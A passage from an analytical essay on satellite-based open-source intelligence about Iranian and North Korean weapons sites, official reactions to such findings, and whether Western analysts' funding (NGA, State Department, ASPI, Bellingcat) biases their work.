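Baghaei was answering President Trump, who had said the day before that the United States might soon strike the site. Baghaei called the American interest in the mountain a pretext for aggression. In September 2026, after another threat from Trump, the ministry called reports of activity there baseless, according to Ammon News' *Iran says reports about activity in Pickaxe Mountain are baseless* (2026). Days earlier, Grossi had said that remote images showed movement at the site, though his inspectors did not know what was going on, according to Israel National News' *IAEA confirms signs of activity at Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). The ministry was therefore contradicting the UN agency as well as Trump.

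The agency has asked Iran for information about the mountain and for access to it, but Iran has reportedly never replied, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*.

### Mojdeh and Taleghan 2

Since the 2025 war the institute has also followed two sites that Israel bombed. One of them, Mojdeh in northern Tehran, was the headquarters of an organisation that succeeded Iran's early nuclear weapons programme, the Amad Plan. Israel struck it twice on 18 June 2025. Images from 3 July showed workers starting to clear debris, and by 19 August several damaged buildings were gone. The institute concluded that Iran was probably removing evidence of weapons research.

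Every city clears away bombed buildings, so the demolition proves little on its own. The speed is more suggestive, because debris still lay in the roads at the bombed Isfahan plant when Rodgers described it that autumn. But Mojdeh is next to a university in the capital, which might be reason enough to clear it first.

*Clean-up of Iran site likely to erase any evidence of nuclear work* (Landay, 2025) reports that Iran's UN mission did not immediately answer a request for comment. Inspectors can't settle the matter either. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Shows Sanitization Effort at the Attacked Mojdeh Site* notes that the IAEA was never able to visit, so it has no earlier samples or measurements for comparison.

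Israel destroyed Taleghan 2, a building inside the Parchin complex, in October 2024, and Iran had started rebuilding it by May 2025. Images from that autumn showed a long metal cylinder that the institute thought looked like a chamber for testing high explosives. By 17 January 2026, concrete covered nearly the whole building. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026), in *Concrete Sarcophagus at Taleghan 2 Nears Completion*, considered the site strategically important but could not determine its purpose from the images. In February, an analyst from another group, Contested Ground, also thought Iran had probably covered the roof with soil, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Satellite Images Show Iran Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*.

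Israel bombed Taleghan 2 again in March 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran agreed on an interim memorandum under which Iran would not advance its nuclear programme for 60 days. Satellite images soon showed crews sealing the holes in Taleghan 2's roof. Crissy (2026), in *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site*, writes that the repairs could breach the memorandum. That depends on whether the site belongs to the nuclear programme, which the images don't show.

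By 13 September Iran had put up a tarpaulin that hid the building work from satellites. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* reports the institute's findings and the Israeli army's account of the site, but no Iranian response to either. The tarpaulin may be Iran's clearest reaction, although Iran has at least as much reason to hide the site from Israeli bombers as from the institute.

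The bombing has given Iran a new reason to distrust outside observers. When the same interviewer asked Pezeshkian whether UN inspectors were Israeli agents, he said that nobody had confirmed who was responsible for Iran's intelligence leaks but that some people suspected the inspectors. He also blamed technology that could reveal "information and addresses". Israel has its own satellites and spies and would hardly need the institute to find Taleghan 2. But a government under attack will be reluctant to explain even a harmless building to outsiders.

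In November 2026 the IAEA asked Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the interruption meant blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster's site (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

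### North Korea's missile bases and Seoul's objection

On 12 November 2018, five months after Trump met Kim Jong-un in Singapore, CSIS reported that it had located 13 undeclared North Korean missile bases. It used a satellite image from March to describe in detail one of them, Sakkanmol, an operational base for short-range missiles.

South Korea was the first to object. Its presidential office dismissed the findings the next day as "nothing new" and criticised the *New York Times* for its coverage. A spokesperson said that North Korea had never promised to dismantle the base and had "never deceived" Trump, according to NK News' *“Nothing new” in Monday’s CSIS report on North Korean missile bases*.

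Seoul reasonably objected to the word "deceived". The image predated the summit, so it could not show that Kim had broken a promise made there. Calling a base "undeclared" also suggests that North Korea had agreed to declare it. UN resolutions had long banned the country's ballistic missile programme, but violating them is different from cheating on a deal with Trump. A reader could accept all of CSIS's findings about Sakkanmol and still reject the accusation of deception.

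Joshua Pollack, an American specialist in nuclear and missile programmes, makes the same argument in the title of his article *Who's Deceiving Whom?* (2018). He strongly supported open-source analysis in principle, because governments choose which intelligence to release. He also noted that think tanks gave North Korea an unusually large share of their attention, which can make one country look worse than others. If open-source analysis is to be a check on governments, news coverage has to keep what an image shows separate from what it might mean for diplomacy.

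A government can evidently object to a finding because it is inconvenient, whatever the analyst's nationality. South Korea is an American ally and the most likely target of short-range missiles based at Sakkanmol, so it had no obvious reason to distrust CSIS for being American. But President Moon Jae-in had risked a great deal politically on talks with the North, and the report threatened them. Zarif and Araghchi likewise complained that the institute's images would damage diplomacy.

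Seoul's dismissal also made the finding more believable. By saying "nothing new", South Korean officials admitted that they already knew about the base, at a time when they wanted the talks to succeed. The admission went against their interest, so it supports the finding about Sakkanmol, though it doesn't confirm all 13 sites.

NK News reports that several North Korean outlets later called the CSIS report insulting and "full of lies and errors". This accusation was too general for outsiders to check, unlike Iran's story about the dam road. It was also unlikely to persuade anyone that the Sakkanmol base did not exist, because Seoul had already said it knew about the base.

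CSIS went on publishing studies of individual bases. One of them, *Undeclared North Korea* (2025), describes Sinpung-dong, a base 27 kilometres from the Chinese border that probably houses six to nine intercontinental missiles. CSIS had traced the base's construction in images from about 2004 to 2014 and was confident that it existed, but was much less sure what it contained. It had no reliable information about the unit there and had not confirmed the type of missile. It first took two odd structures for tunnel entrances, then for possible launch positions, and later suggested that they might be unfinished warehouses.

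North Korea was not known to have mentioned Sinpung-dong in public before CSIS published its report in August 2025. But it had planted trees and bushes over some of the entrances, which made them hard to find except in winter. The planting began long before the report, so North Korea was hiding the entrances from satellites in general, not reacting to CSIS.

### When do the two governments engage on substance?

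Iran engages more than North Korea does, but mostly with inspectors. It gave its fullest answers, including documents, site visits and a photograph, in the autumn of 2015, when the IAEA had a right to ask and a nuclear deal gave Iran something to gain. In public, Iran was just as dismissive of the agency as of the institute. Its private cooperation doesn't show that it trusted the agency, since the agency had more to offer than any think tank.

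Iran gave the institute short explanations at best, and only during diplomacy, in 2015 and April 2025. Its ministers also attacked the institute's motives most directly at those times. By 2026, when the United States and Israel were bombing Iran and no inspectors were at the damaged sites, Iranian officials were issuing flat denials to Trump.

Iran still has to accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea has left. Outside monitors, such as the UN's former panel of sanctions experts and its successor, can report on North Korea but cannot enter the country. North Korea would gain little by correcting a think tank's account of a missile base, and a detailed correction would reveal military secrets. It has been more open about weapons it wanted others to fear, and eventually confirmed where it had conducted its first two nuclear tests.

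## How much of the charge of bias is true?

Officials in Moscow, Beijing and Tehran have all described Western open-source analysts as instruments of hostile governments. This charge combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false. A think tank can accept a government's funding without following its orders, and it can study only that government's adversaries and still report on them accurately.

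### An intelligence agency as publisher

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) advertises the most direct link between open-source research and American intelligence. It runs Tearline, a public website for research by universities and think tanks, which published RAND's study of night-time light in Xinjiang. NGA's *Tearline Project 2024 Yearbook* (2024) lists contributors such as Yale, the Smithsonian and 38 North, a Washington group that monitors North Korea. According to NGA, CSIS has worked with Tearline on a study of North Korean railways. That doesn't mean the agency had any part in CSIS's 2018 report on missile bases, which annoyed Seoul.

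Under NGA's published terms, contributors get free access to commercial satellite images and agree to document a particular topic. The agency comments on their methods but says it has no control over their conclusions, and contributors keep the copyright. It does control what appears on its own site, where it publishes outside work "at its discretion", according to its disclaimer.

The agency also says openly that it wants the articles for its own use. It lists internal citation as one of Tearline's purposes and tells contributors how intelligence agencies have used their work. A Chinese official who called the articles intelligence products would be describing them much as one contributing group does. GDIL's page *Tearline* says that the group's members work with the agency to produce "intelligence reports" and that the agency helps with fact-checking.

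Of the 14 articles in the 2024 yearbook, five are about North Korea, four about Chinese activity in other countries and two about Russia. The other three cover water in Belgium and Namibia and a railway in Kazakhstan. None is about American forces. The agency says that contributors suggest subjects they care about, which may well be true, because it doesn't need to assign topics if it offers free images and an official readership to people who already share its interests.

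One article in the yearbook shows how findings can be slanted without anyone changing a result. Jacob Aronson and colleagues tracked damage to 61,543 buildings in Ukraine's Donetsk region during the first year of the full-scale war. Museums, libraries and other cultural buildings were 68% more likely to be damaged than other buildings, but only where the two armies were contesting a town. The researchers write that their data cannot identify who did the damage, and that both armies stood to gain from hitting cultural buildings. Yet in their summary they write that Russia targets such buildings at a higher rate. They had a reason to suspect Russia, because its forces were more often attacking dug-in defenders, but this is an inference about the war in general, and they did not measure it.

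### The State Department and the Yale lab

The State Department was more closely involved in the Conflict Observatory, which it launched in May 2022 to document war crimes in Ukraine. In the launch statement, which HSToday reproduced, the department committed an initial $6 million and promised accountability for "Russia's horrific actions". It had therefore blamed Russia before the programme's researchers had reported anything. On a video page titled *U.S. Department of State*, the mapping company Esri, one of the programme's partners, presents the programme as a way for the department to use scientific methods.

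Another partner was the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale's School of Public Health. In the summer of 2022 the Biden administration gave the lab "a specific task", its director told a US Senate subcommittee (Raymond, 2025, *Testimony of Nathaniel A. Raymond*). The task was to investigate reports that Russia was systematically taking children from occupied parts of Ukraine.

The lab's staff doubted that they could trace the children until they found that local officials had posted selfies with them, many of which revealed the location. The staff then monitored those places by satellite. In 2023 an analyst noticed teal and yellow wallpaper behind a supposed Russian orphan in an online photograph and recognised it from a Russian propaganda picture. That discovery led the lab to Russia's adoption websites, and the staff eventually found at least 314 children from Ukraine who were listed there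 or already living with Russian families.

Russia can fairly say that Washington chose what to investigate. But much of what was found came from Russian officials, and their selfies are evidence against their own interest no matter who paid for the search.

The lab also depended on the government for satellite data. Raymond told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the programme supported "independent researchers", but that without it the lab would have lacked the satellite data it needed to publish this work, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The US State Department also used the results in its diplomacy. Its *Accountability for War Crimes and Other Atrocities in Ukraine* (2022) publicised a Conflict Observatory report on forced deportations the day the report came out, and called on Russia to stop the deportations.

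In February 2025 the Trump administration ended funding for the lab's work on Ukraine. A State Department spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, said the programmes it had cut fell outside "what mattered to this administration", according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department restarts funding for organization tracking abducted Ukrainian children*. After protests from Congress, the department paid for six more weeks so that the lab could hand over its data, which went to the Ukrainian government and Europol, the EU's police agency. The department ended the funding again in June.

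The lab has survived on donations since then, always close to running out of money. In late 2025 its staff expected the money to last until January (Yale Daily News, *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*). In April 2026 the forecast was that it would last until 1 May (CT Mirror, 2026), and now the forecast is around Christmas (Stanovych, 2026, *Ukraine has returned 2,881 children Russia deported or forcibly transferred since 2022*).

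The government stopped paying the lab just as it was reopening diplomacy with Moscow, and the lab kept publishing the same kind of conclusions. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether the money shaped the findings, and the result makes it unlikely that the lab was writing what Washington wanted to hear. But the experiment is imperfect. Raymond says the new donors include many Ukrainian grandmothers, and Raufoglu reports in *Yale Tracking Of Ukrainian Children Taken By Russia At Risk* that the lab has competed for a place in a $25 million State Department programme. Raymond also told the senators that any peace settlement should depend on the return of all the children, which is a political demand as well as a humanitarian one.

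The lab's totals deserve more caution than its individual cases. It now estimates that Russia has moved up to 38,601 children to its own territory or occupied Crimea (Taradiuk, 2026, *Up to 38,601 Ukrainian children forcibly moved to Russia and occupied Crimea*). Raymond's earlier estimate of at least 35,000 included children in Russia's custody both temporarily and permanently, so it was not a count of stolen children still missing. Some of the criticism comes from Ukraine. In *Russia’s relocation of Ukrainian children*, written for the human rights outlet ZMINA, Мирний (2026) objected that another total would do little to help anyone find the children or investigate the crimes.

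Russian prosecutors banned Yale by declaring the whole university an "undesirable organisation", the label they had given Bellingcat in 2022. *Russia labels Yale University as 'undesirable organization'* (2025), a Xinhua report in China Daily, dates the announcement to 8 July 2025, although *Yale University*, a page by the Russian repression monitor OVD-Info, dates the listing to 23 June. The Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press linked the ban to the lab in *Russia declares Yale University “undesirable” after it tracked 30,000 stolen Ukrainian children*, but the prosecutors' reported reasons don't mention the lab. They accused Yale of training opposition leaders, including associates of Alexei Navalny, and of looking for legal grounds to spend frozen Russian assets on Ukraine's army.

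### A finding that embarrassed a partner

The Conflict Observatory also worked on Sudan, where its findings were less convenient for the US government. In October 2024, *Foreign Facilitators of Weapons Fueling Sudan's Civil War* (Lynch, 2024) concluded with "near certainty" that the United Arab Emirates had helped to arm the Rapid Support Forces, one side in the civil war. The United States had named the UAE a "major defense partner" a month earlier. The State Department paid for the report, and an outside review board approved it.

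The researchers matched satellite images of an airport in Chad with the position signals that aircraft broadcast. They identified seven flights from the UAE by four cargo planes, three of which UN investigators had already linked to arms shipments to Libya. Nobody saw the cargo, but the researchers inferred that it was weapons, based on the planes' history, military construction at the airport and the lack of a local emergency big enough to explain so many flights. They expressed "near certainty", which means at least 95% in the US intelligence standard they adopted. That seems high for evidence of this kind.

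The finding against the UAE was less surprising than it first looks, because a UN panel had already called the allegations credible and the report also accused Iran of arming the other side. Still, a department that dictated conclusions would probably have withheld the finding.

| | Tearline | Conflict Observatory |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Contributors propose, NGA agrees | The State Department gave Yale its task on children |
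| Satellite images | NGA pays | The US government supplied them |
| Review | NGA comments on methods and wording | An outside board reviewed the Sudan report |
| Conclusions | Authors decide, according to NGA | No sign of dictation, and one finding against a US partner |
| Official use | Intelligence agencies cite the work | The department used it to press Russia |

### Where analysts choose to look

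Selective attention is the strongest part of the charge. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* argues that American money and technology steer private monitoring towards countries that already worry American and allied leaders. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian call this a "selective gaze", a phrase they take from Rothe and Shim's (2018) work on activists' use of satellite images.

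They describe how it sustains itself. A government names an adversary's programme as a concern, or somebody passes on a tip. Analysts buy images of the site and publish what they find, newspapers report it, and politicians call for an investigation. The investigation raises new questions, so the analysts buy more images. This process crowds out other subjects. Throughout it, anything hidden is treated as suspicious, which the three authors, following Lawrence (2020), call the "clandestineness" narrative.

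Such a pattern can mislead even if every finding is correct. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 military sites, ten of which break some rule. Analysts who study 50 sites in A and five in B should expect to find five violations in A and probably none in B. A reader who counted these findings would think A was a much worse offender than B. To compare the two fairly, the reader would also need to know how many sites the analysts had examined without finding a violation, which they seldom publish.

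Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian argue this without counting sites. The Tearline yearbook fits their argument well, but one would expect that of an intelligence agency's outlet.

Open countries need less remote watching, which is a good reply to the charge of bias. Congress debates the Pentagon's budget in public, and American reporters can sue for documents. A satellite image of an American missile field would add little to what the Air Force already publishes. In 2021, by contrast, satellite images of China's silos were almost the only public evidence that they existed. An unprejudiced analyst with a limited budget would therefore still spend it on China.

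Private groups in the West have also watched American forces closely, often using documents instead of satellite images. The Natural Resources Defense Council's databooks began with American weapons. The Federation of American Scientists regularly estimates the US arsenal, and since 2022 it has used Pentagon budget documents to show that RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England, was being readied for American nuclear bombs. Airwars, a London group, began in 2014 by counting civilians killed in air strikes by the US-led coalition against Islamic State. Bellingcat found that a study app revealed where nuclear weapons were stored, and Nathan Ruser, later of ASPI, noticed that a fitness app revealed information about American bases.

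The reply works less well for America's allies. Israel is much more secretive about its nuclear weapons than the United States is, yet its Dimona site has received far less attention from think tanks than Iran's sites have, partly for legal reasons. *Raising standards*, a 2019 article by Puccioni and Ashdown in *Jane's Intelligence Review*, notes that governments can limit the areas where companies sell images. A 1996 US law, which had no equivalent for Iran, stopped American companies from selling images of Israel that were sharper than those available from foreign sellers. Until 2020, this kept them at a resolution of about two metres.

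### Mistakes and who caught them

Analysts have made mistakes about Washington's adversaries. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015), a report for the European Commission's research service, collects several. In one case, a cotton-spinning factory at Hasakah in north-east Syria was suspected of being a secret uranium enrichment plant. A German journalist, Paul-Anton Krüger, interviewed the chief engineer who had built it, and bloggers and their readers helped to find photographs and other evidence online.

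In 2013 a man who described himself as a former CIA analyst found a "mystery complex" in western China on Google Earth, and a *Wired* magazine blog spread the story. Stefan Geens, who blogged about online maps and knew the area, explained that it was an industrial park. Pabian also lists a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like a reactor under construction but was a hotel.

The most damaging error was the 2011 Georgetown claim about hidden Chinese warheads. Phillip Karber, the former Pentagon strategist who led the work, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000, when most specialists estimated about 240. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists replied that China had not produced nearly enough plutonium and enriched uranium for that many. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, another American group, traced the number to Chinese websites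 that had recycled an unsupported essay from the 1990s.

In every case where the corrector is known, Westerners corrected other Westerners, and the correction helped Syria or China. Jeffrey Lewis's team had likewise exposed the fake Iranian site in 2015. This pattern suggests that the analysts were not coordinating a campaign. The later work on the silos by Kristensen's organisation is also more believable because the organisation had publicly resisted a much more alarming claim about the same arsenal.

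But uncoordinated analysts can still share assumptions. All of these errors made the target state look more dangerous than it was. Pabian was collecting false alarms, so we can't tell from his examples how often analysts miss a real weapons site, and nobody seems to have measured the overall error rate. Selective attention would produce a pattern like this, because analysts who search Syria for centrifuges will sometimes mistake a cotton mill for a centrifuge plant, and nobody is searching Belgium.

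Errors by open-source analysts are also not reliably corrected. According to Puccioni and Ashdown, government agencies normally have a second analyst check an image before anyone circulates a conclusion. Outside government, they found little formal training, too few qualified reviewers and rivalry between organisations, so people could publish errors with little rebuke. Some of the people best able to spot mistakes used to work in intelligence, and secrecy agreements may prevent them from correcting those mistakes in public.

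### How the West treats Chinese analysts

If Western governments rejected similar evidence from China because of its origin, they would have little standing to complain when Beijing did the same to theirs. The obvious test is the South China Sea Probing Initiative, a group at Peking University that started work in 2019. It tracks American warships and reconnaissance aircraft near China, largely from the position signals they broadcast, and publishes counts of their patrols.

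This group shows most of the signs of alignment that Beijing sees in ASPI. It belongs to a state university, and it concentrates on American activity in waters where China's navy and coast guard are also very active. Western news agencies have nevertheless reported its counts, usually describing it as a Beijing think tank. This practice seems reasonable, since it gives readers the figures along with a warning about their origin.

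American officials usually answer questions about such patrols by saying that US forces operate wherever international law allows. This defends the patrols without confirming any particular count, much as China's foreign ministry avoided confirming the silos. Britain's defence ministry responded similarly to questions about the Federation of American Scientists' findings on Lakenheath, citing its policy of neither confirming nor denying where nuclear weapons are. Democracies, too, stay silent about military sites that an outside analyst has described correctly.

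Washington would find it harder to object to the Chinese group's method because the State Department paid for Lynch's report on Sudan, which used the same kind of aircraft signals. Crews can switch the signals off and coverage is patchy, so any count may be too low, whether of Emirati cargo planes or American spy planes.

Western analysts have also relied on private individuals in China. In 2012, when North Korea paraded new missiles on large trucks, bloggers in China identified the trucks as Chinese-made. According to Pabian, American analysts followed up by using the manufacturer's published dimensions to help find buildings where North Korea might test the launchers. But the identification embarrassed Beijing, so it was easy to believe, and the case is little evidence of how the same analysts would receive a Chinese finding that embarrassed Washington.

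The US government does sometimes judge Chinese organisations by who owns them. In 2020 the State Department designated Xinhua, *China Daily* and other state media as "foreign missions", treating them as part of the Chinese government and requiring them to report their staff and property. Americans can still quote them freely, whereas a Russian who cites Bellingcat risks prosecution. There is little evidence on how Washington treats Chinese open-source groups, and no dispute with one has yet become as serious as those over MH17 or Xinjiang.

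### Which parts of the charge hold

Beijing and Moscow are right that Western governments pay for some of this work, use it, and occasionally choose its subject. They are also right that analysts watch America's adversaries more than its allies, and openness explains only part of the difference. The claim that governments dictate the findings has much less support. It fits poorly with the Sudan report, the Yale lab's survival and Westerners' corrections of one another.

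A third state should therefore be most sceptical of the overall picture that many reports create, because it depends on where analysts looked. It should also be wary of claims about what a building is for or who ordered an attack, because these rely most on the analyst's assumptions. It has far less reason to discount the location of a silo or a selfie that a Russian official posted, because it can check these without trusting whoever found them.

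## What has disclosing funding, staff and methods achieved?

A third state that can't tell whether an analyst is neutral or hostile learns little from the analyst's report. The usual remedy is to disclose who pays for the work, who does it and how. Readers will believe a group's reports more if its accounts suggest that it is neutral, but less than before if the accounts reveal a hostile backer. A group with such a backer therefore has a reason not to disclose it, and readers who know this may suspect any group that keeps its funding secret.

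### What ASPI's accounts show

ASPI, the Canberra think tank that mapped detention sites in Xinjiang, itemises its income in its *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025), and most entries give the payer, the amount and the purpose. It received A$14.3 million in 2024–25. The US State Department paid about A$790,000, or 5.5% of the total, for three projects. Australia's federal government supplied about two-thirds, including A$6.5 million in operating grants from the Department of Defence.

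The Australian government also owns ASPI outright, and the defence minister appoints its council, which includes a nominee of the opposition leader. Eight visiting fellows worked there during the year, all on loan from government bodies in Australia, the United States, Japan, South Korea and France. One came from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. A Chinese official looking for signs of alignment would find more in Canberra than in Washington.

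But ASPI's China research depended much more on American money than ASPI as a whole did. Wong (2025) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* article *U.S. Foreign-Aid Halt Is Making Scrutiny of China Even Harder* that US government grants made up 10 to 12% of ASPI's funding but financed about 70% of its China research since 2019. Both figures can be right because China research takes up a small part of ASPI's spending, at most 14 to 17% even if all the US grants went to it.

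The annual reports don't sort spending by the country studied, so nobody could have worked out the 70% figure from them. ASPI supplied it while explaining what it stood to lose from the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid in early 2025. Danielle Cave, its director of strategy and research, told the *Journal* that other governments eagerly read the China work but gave small grants or avoided the subject for fear of upsetting Beijing. Cave was looking for new donors, so had a reason to say this. But if this is true, pressure from Beijing helped make the research dependent on Washington.

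The freeze led ASPI to stop China-related projects on cybersecurity and technology worth about US$1.2 million, according to Wong. Capital Brief, an Australian news outlet, also reported that ASPI had suspended some of its China research. But State Department funding had already fallen before the freeze, from nearly A$3 million (about US$1.9 million) in 2022–23 to about A$1.26 million in 2023–24, according to ASPI's (2025) accounts for the later year.

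These figures show that a donor in Washington largely determined how much ASPI could find out about China, but not that the donor influenced what ASPI found. Cave also said ASPI planned to charge for some of its more popular research, particularly on China, which would make that work harder for outsiders to check.

### How Beijing used the figures

On 11 March 2025 a reporter from the state-run China News Service asked China's foreign ministry about ASPI's loss of US funding. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that US defence and diplomatic agencies and "arms dealers" had long funded the institute, and that "there is no credibility to speak of", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 11, 2025* (2025). Mao said ASPI's findings had often turned out to be disinformation but gave no example.

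The next day, the *China Daily* article *Australian anti-China think tank decried* (Zhao, 2025) added the 10 to 12% and 70% figures from the *Wall Street Journal* and cited ASPI's own annual report for the US$1.9 million. It left out Cave's explanation of why other governments hadn't paid.

Disclosure therefore gave Beijing better material for an argument it was already making. Officials would probably have kept making it even if ASPI had published nothing.

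The accounts also let other people check Mao's answer. In 2023–24 the US Department of Defense paid ASPI A$1,284 to reimburse travel. Defence companies, including Thales and Raytheon, paid about A$443,000, or 3.6% of ASPI's income. Mao was right about the State Department and the defence companies, though these companies' share was small. The claim about American defence agencies had almost no basis for that year, although Mao may have had earlier years in mind.

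Such checks still take some care, because a funder's category can change from year to year. ASPI listed Leidos Australia, part of an American defence contractor, under "defence industries" in 2023–24 and under "private sector" a year later. Because ASPI names the company in both years, a reader can move the A$50,000 back to "defence industries", which would be impossible if ASPI published only the totals.

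### Bellingcat's donors and Russia's ban

Bellingcat takes almost no government money but reveals less about its donors. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports income of €10.7 million, of which €62,172 came from governments. The report names eight funders, including the European Commission, the Dutch Postcode Lottery and the Sigrid Rausing Trust, without saying how much each gave. Other supporters asked Bellingcat not to name them. Income more than doubled in a year, mainly because grants from other non-profit organisations rose from €2.3 million to €8.3 million. The accounts don't identify who gave the extra €6 million.

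According to Bellingcat's *Fundraising & Gift Acceptance* (2025), the group refuses money from national governments, political parties and politicians. It may take project funding from intergovernmental bodies such as the European Commission or the UN, although Moscow is unlikely to consider the Commission neutral, since the EU has had sanctions on Russia since 2014. No single funder may supply more than 15% of the annual budget, but Bellingcat's accounts don't give amounts for each donor, so the public has to trust the group and its auditors that it keeps to this limit.

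Bellingcat lets institutional funders stay unnamed partly because Russia declared it an "undesirable organisation" in 2022, which could expose funders to reprisals. Bellingcat and its auditors always know who the donors are, and it tries to keep the share from publicly anonymous donors below half of its budget. Withholding their names still makes it harder for Bellingcat to disprove Russian claims about secret backers. Smaller groups that study China have a similar problem. Wong reports that many would not discuss their losses from the aid freeze openly, because doing so could reveal their American funding and endanger partners in China.

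| | ASPI, 2024–25 | Bellingcat, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$14.3 million | €10.7 million |
| Share from governments | About 80%, mostly Australian | 0.6% |
| Donors | Nearly all named, with amounts and purposes | Eight named, without amounts |
| What outsiders can't check | How far each area of research depends on one donor | Whether any donor exceeds the 15% limit |

### How common is disclosure?

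Many American think tanks disclose much less than ASPI does. Transparify, a project based in Tbilisi, Georgia, used to rate think tanks from zero to five stars for financial openness. To count as transparent, a group had to disclose the sources of more than 85% of its funding (Transparify, 2016). A group that made full use of Bellingcat's allowance for anonymous donors would fail that test.

Think tanks scored poorly in Transparify's early ratings. SEI, an environmental research institute that earned five stars, reports that 169 think tanks averaged 2.2 stars and only 21 got the top rating. By 2016 the project covered 200 think tanks in 47 countries, and almost two-thirds of the British ones had four or five stars. On Think Tanks, a group that studies the sector, reported at the time that openness had become the norm in the United States too.

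More recent American figures are less flattering. Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* scored 50 prominent US think tanks and found nine fully transparent, 23 partly transparent and 18 that named no donors. Its 2026 update, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, covered 75 and found that about 40% named none. The Quincy Institute campaigns against what it calls a militarised foreign policy, and it gave itself four stars out of five on its own scale. Its counts are more trustworthy than its view that the money explains support for war with Iran, because anyone can check whether a think tank publishes a donor list. Quincy's project and the earlier one rated different groups by different rules, so the figures don't show that American openness has declined since 2016.

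North American think tanks may be less open about their funding than those in Asia and Africa. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports a survey in which 35% of North American respondents disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. The survey covers only those that chose to answer. The article also accepts that think tanks under authoritarian governments may have legitimate reasons to keep donors secret, reasons that most North American ones lack.

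A good transparency score doesn't seem to persuade the government that a think tank writes about. CSIS has four stars from the Quincy Institute, but North Korean outlets dismissed its study of missile bases as lies.

### Open Nuclear Network in Vienna

Open Nuclear Network (ONN) was based outside the United States and its allies, an advantage that publishing accounts can't provide. It set up in Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters, and Austria doesn't belong to NATO. Both facts may have appealed to a group that wanted several governments to trust it. But ONN began as a programme of One Earth Future, an American foundation, so an American connection would have been easy to find. Its deputy director, Melissa Hanham, had worked on North Korean weapons at the James Martin Center in California. Another analyst, Jaewoo Shin, specialised in the Korean peninsula.

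ONN's stated aim was to reduce the risk that error or uncertainty would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. In *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*, Hanham and Shin argue that this required analysts to be trustworthy as well as accurate. The article mentions no contact with the North Korean, Chinese or Russian governments, and gives no sign that ONN's Austrian address made them more willing to listen. These omissions are weak evidence, because the article is about ethics.

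ONN's work on conduct is better documented. In July 2019, ONN and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organisation, held a workshop for analysts, journalists and satellite companies. The center's resulting report, *The Gray Spectrum*, describes a field with few professional safeguards. Most participants had taught themselves ethics. When the organisers asked what resources existed to help with ethical decisions about satellite data, participants overwhelmingly said they knew of none.

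The participants proposed a code of conduct, a network for reviewing one another's work before publication, and an ombudsman to investigate complaints of malpractice. The report concedes there is little evidence that codes improve behaviour. Review seems more promising, because it can catch a mistake before a newspaper prints it, but it takes time and analysts feel pressure to publish quickly.

It also matters who does the reviewing. Hanham calls it a "red flag" that the organisers struggled to find people from outside North America and Europe. Western reviewers can spot a misread shadow, but they may share the author's assumptions about why Iran or China builds things. The Stanley Center's report recommends that no single country dominate the drafting of a code. Applying the same advice to a review network would do more to answer a charge of bias.

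ONN made following its code a condition of employment. It also began asking colleagues and trusted outsiders to challenge its analyses before publication, and it prepared procedures for correcting errors publicly. These steps should reduce false alarms, which a foreign government has more reason to care about than where ONN is based. But that government would need a record of how often the reviewers had changed or stopped a report to give ONN credit for these steps.

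Analysts sometimes have good reasons not to publish their methods or findings. In 2017 North Korea released photographs of a silver sphere that it presented as a nuclear warhead. Hanham estimated its size from Kim Jong-un's height and a missile in the background, then withheld the measurements because they might help someone design a weapon. The *Gray Spectrum* report describes a case in which another analyst obtained a satellite image of the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant two days after the 2011 tsunami. The image suggested more danger than Japan's evacuation zone implied. The analyst had four hours to decide what to do with it, and sent it privately to contacts in governments and other organisations because publication might have caused panic and hindered rescuers.

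Both decisions are defensible, but sceptical readers cannot check what an analyst withholds. Governments can also learn how to defeat a method once it is published, as North Korea may have done with its later warhead photographs.

### The dispute over Russia's satellite images

Bellingcat's biggest public embarrassment over its methods also shows the value of openness. After the downing of flight MH17, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian Buk launchers in suspicious places. On 31 May 2015 Bellingcat argued that the ministry had falsely dated the images and altered some of them.

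The claim about alterations relied on error level analysis, in which an analyst resaves a compressed picture at a known quality and maps how much each part changes. A pasted patch may change by a different amount from its surroundings, but a sharp edge or an evenly coloured field may too, so a person has to judge which differences are suspicious. The ministry had also added labels to its pictures, which changes a file without making the scene false.

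A few days later Jens Kriese, a German specialist in image forensics, told Spiegel Online that the technique was subjective and had no proper scientific basis. He compared Bellingcat's use of it to reading coffee grounds. Kriese was right that the technique could not prove forgery, and he was not defending Russia's account of the crash.

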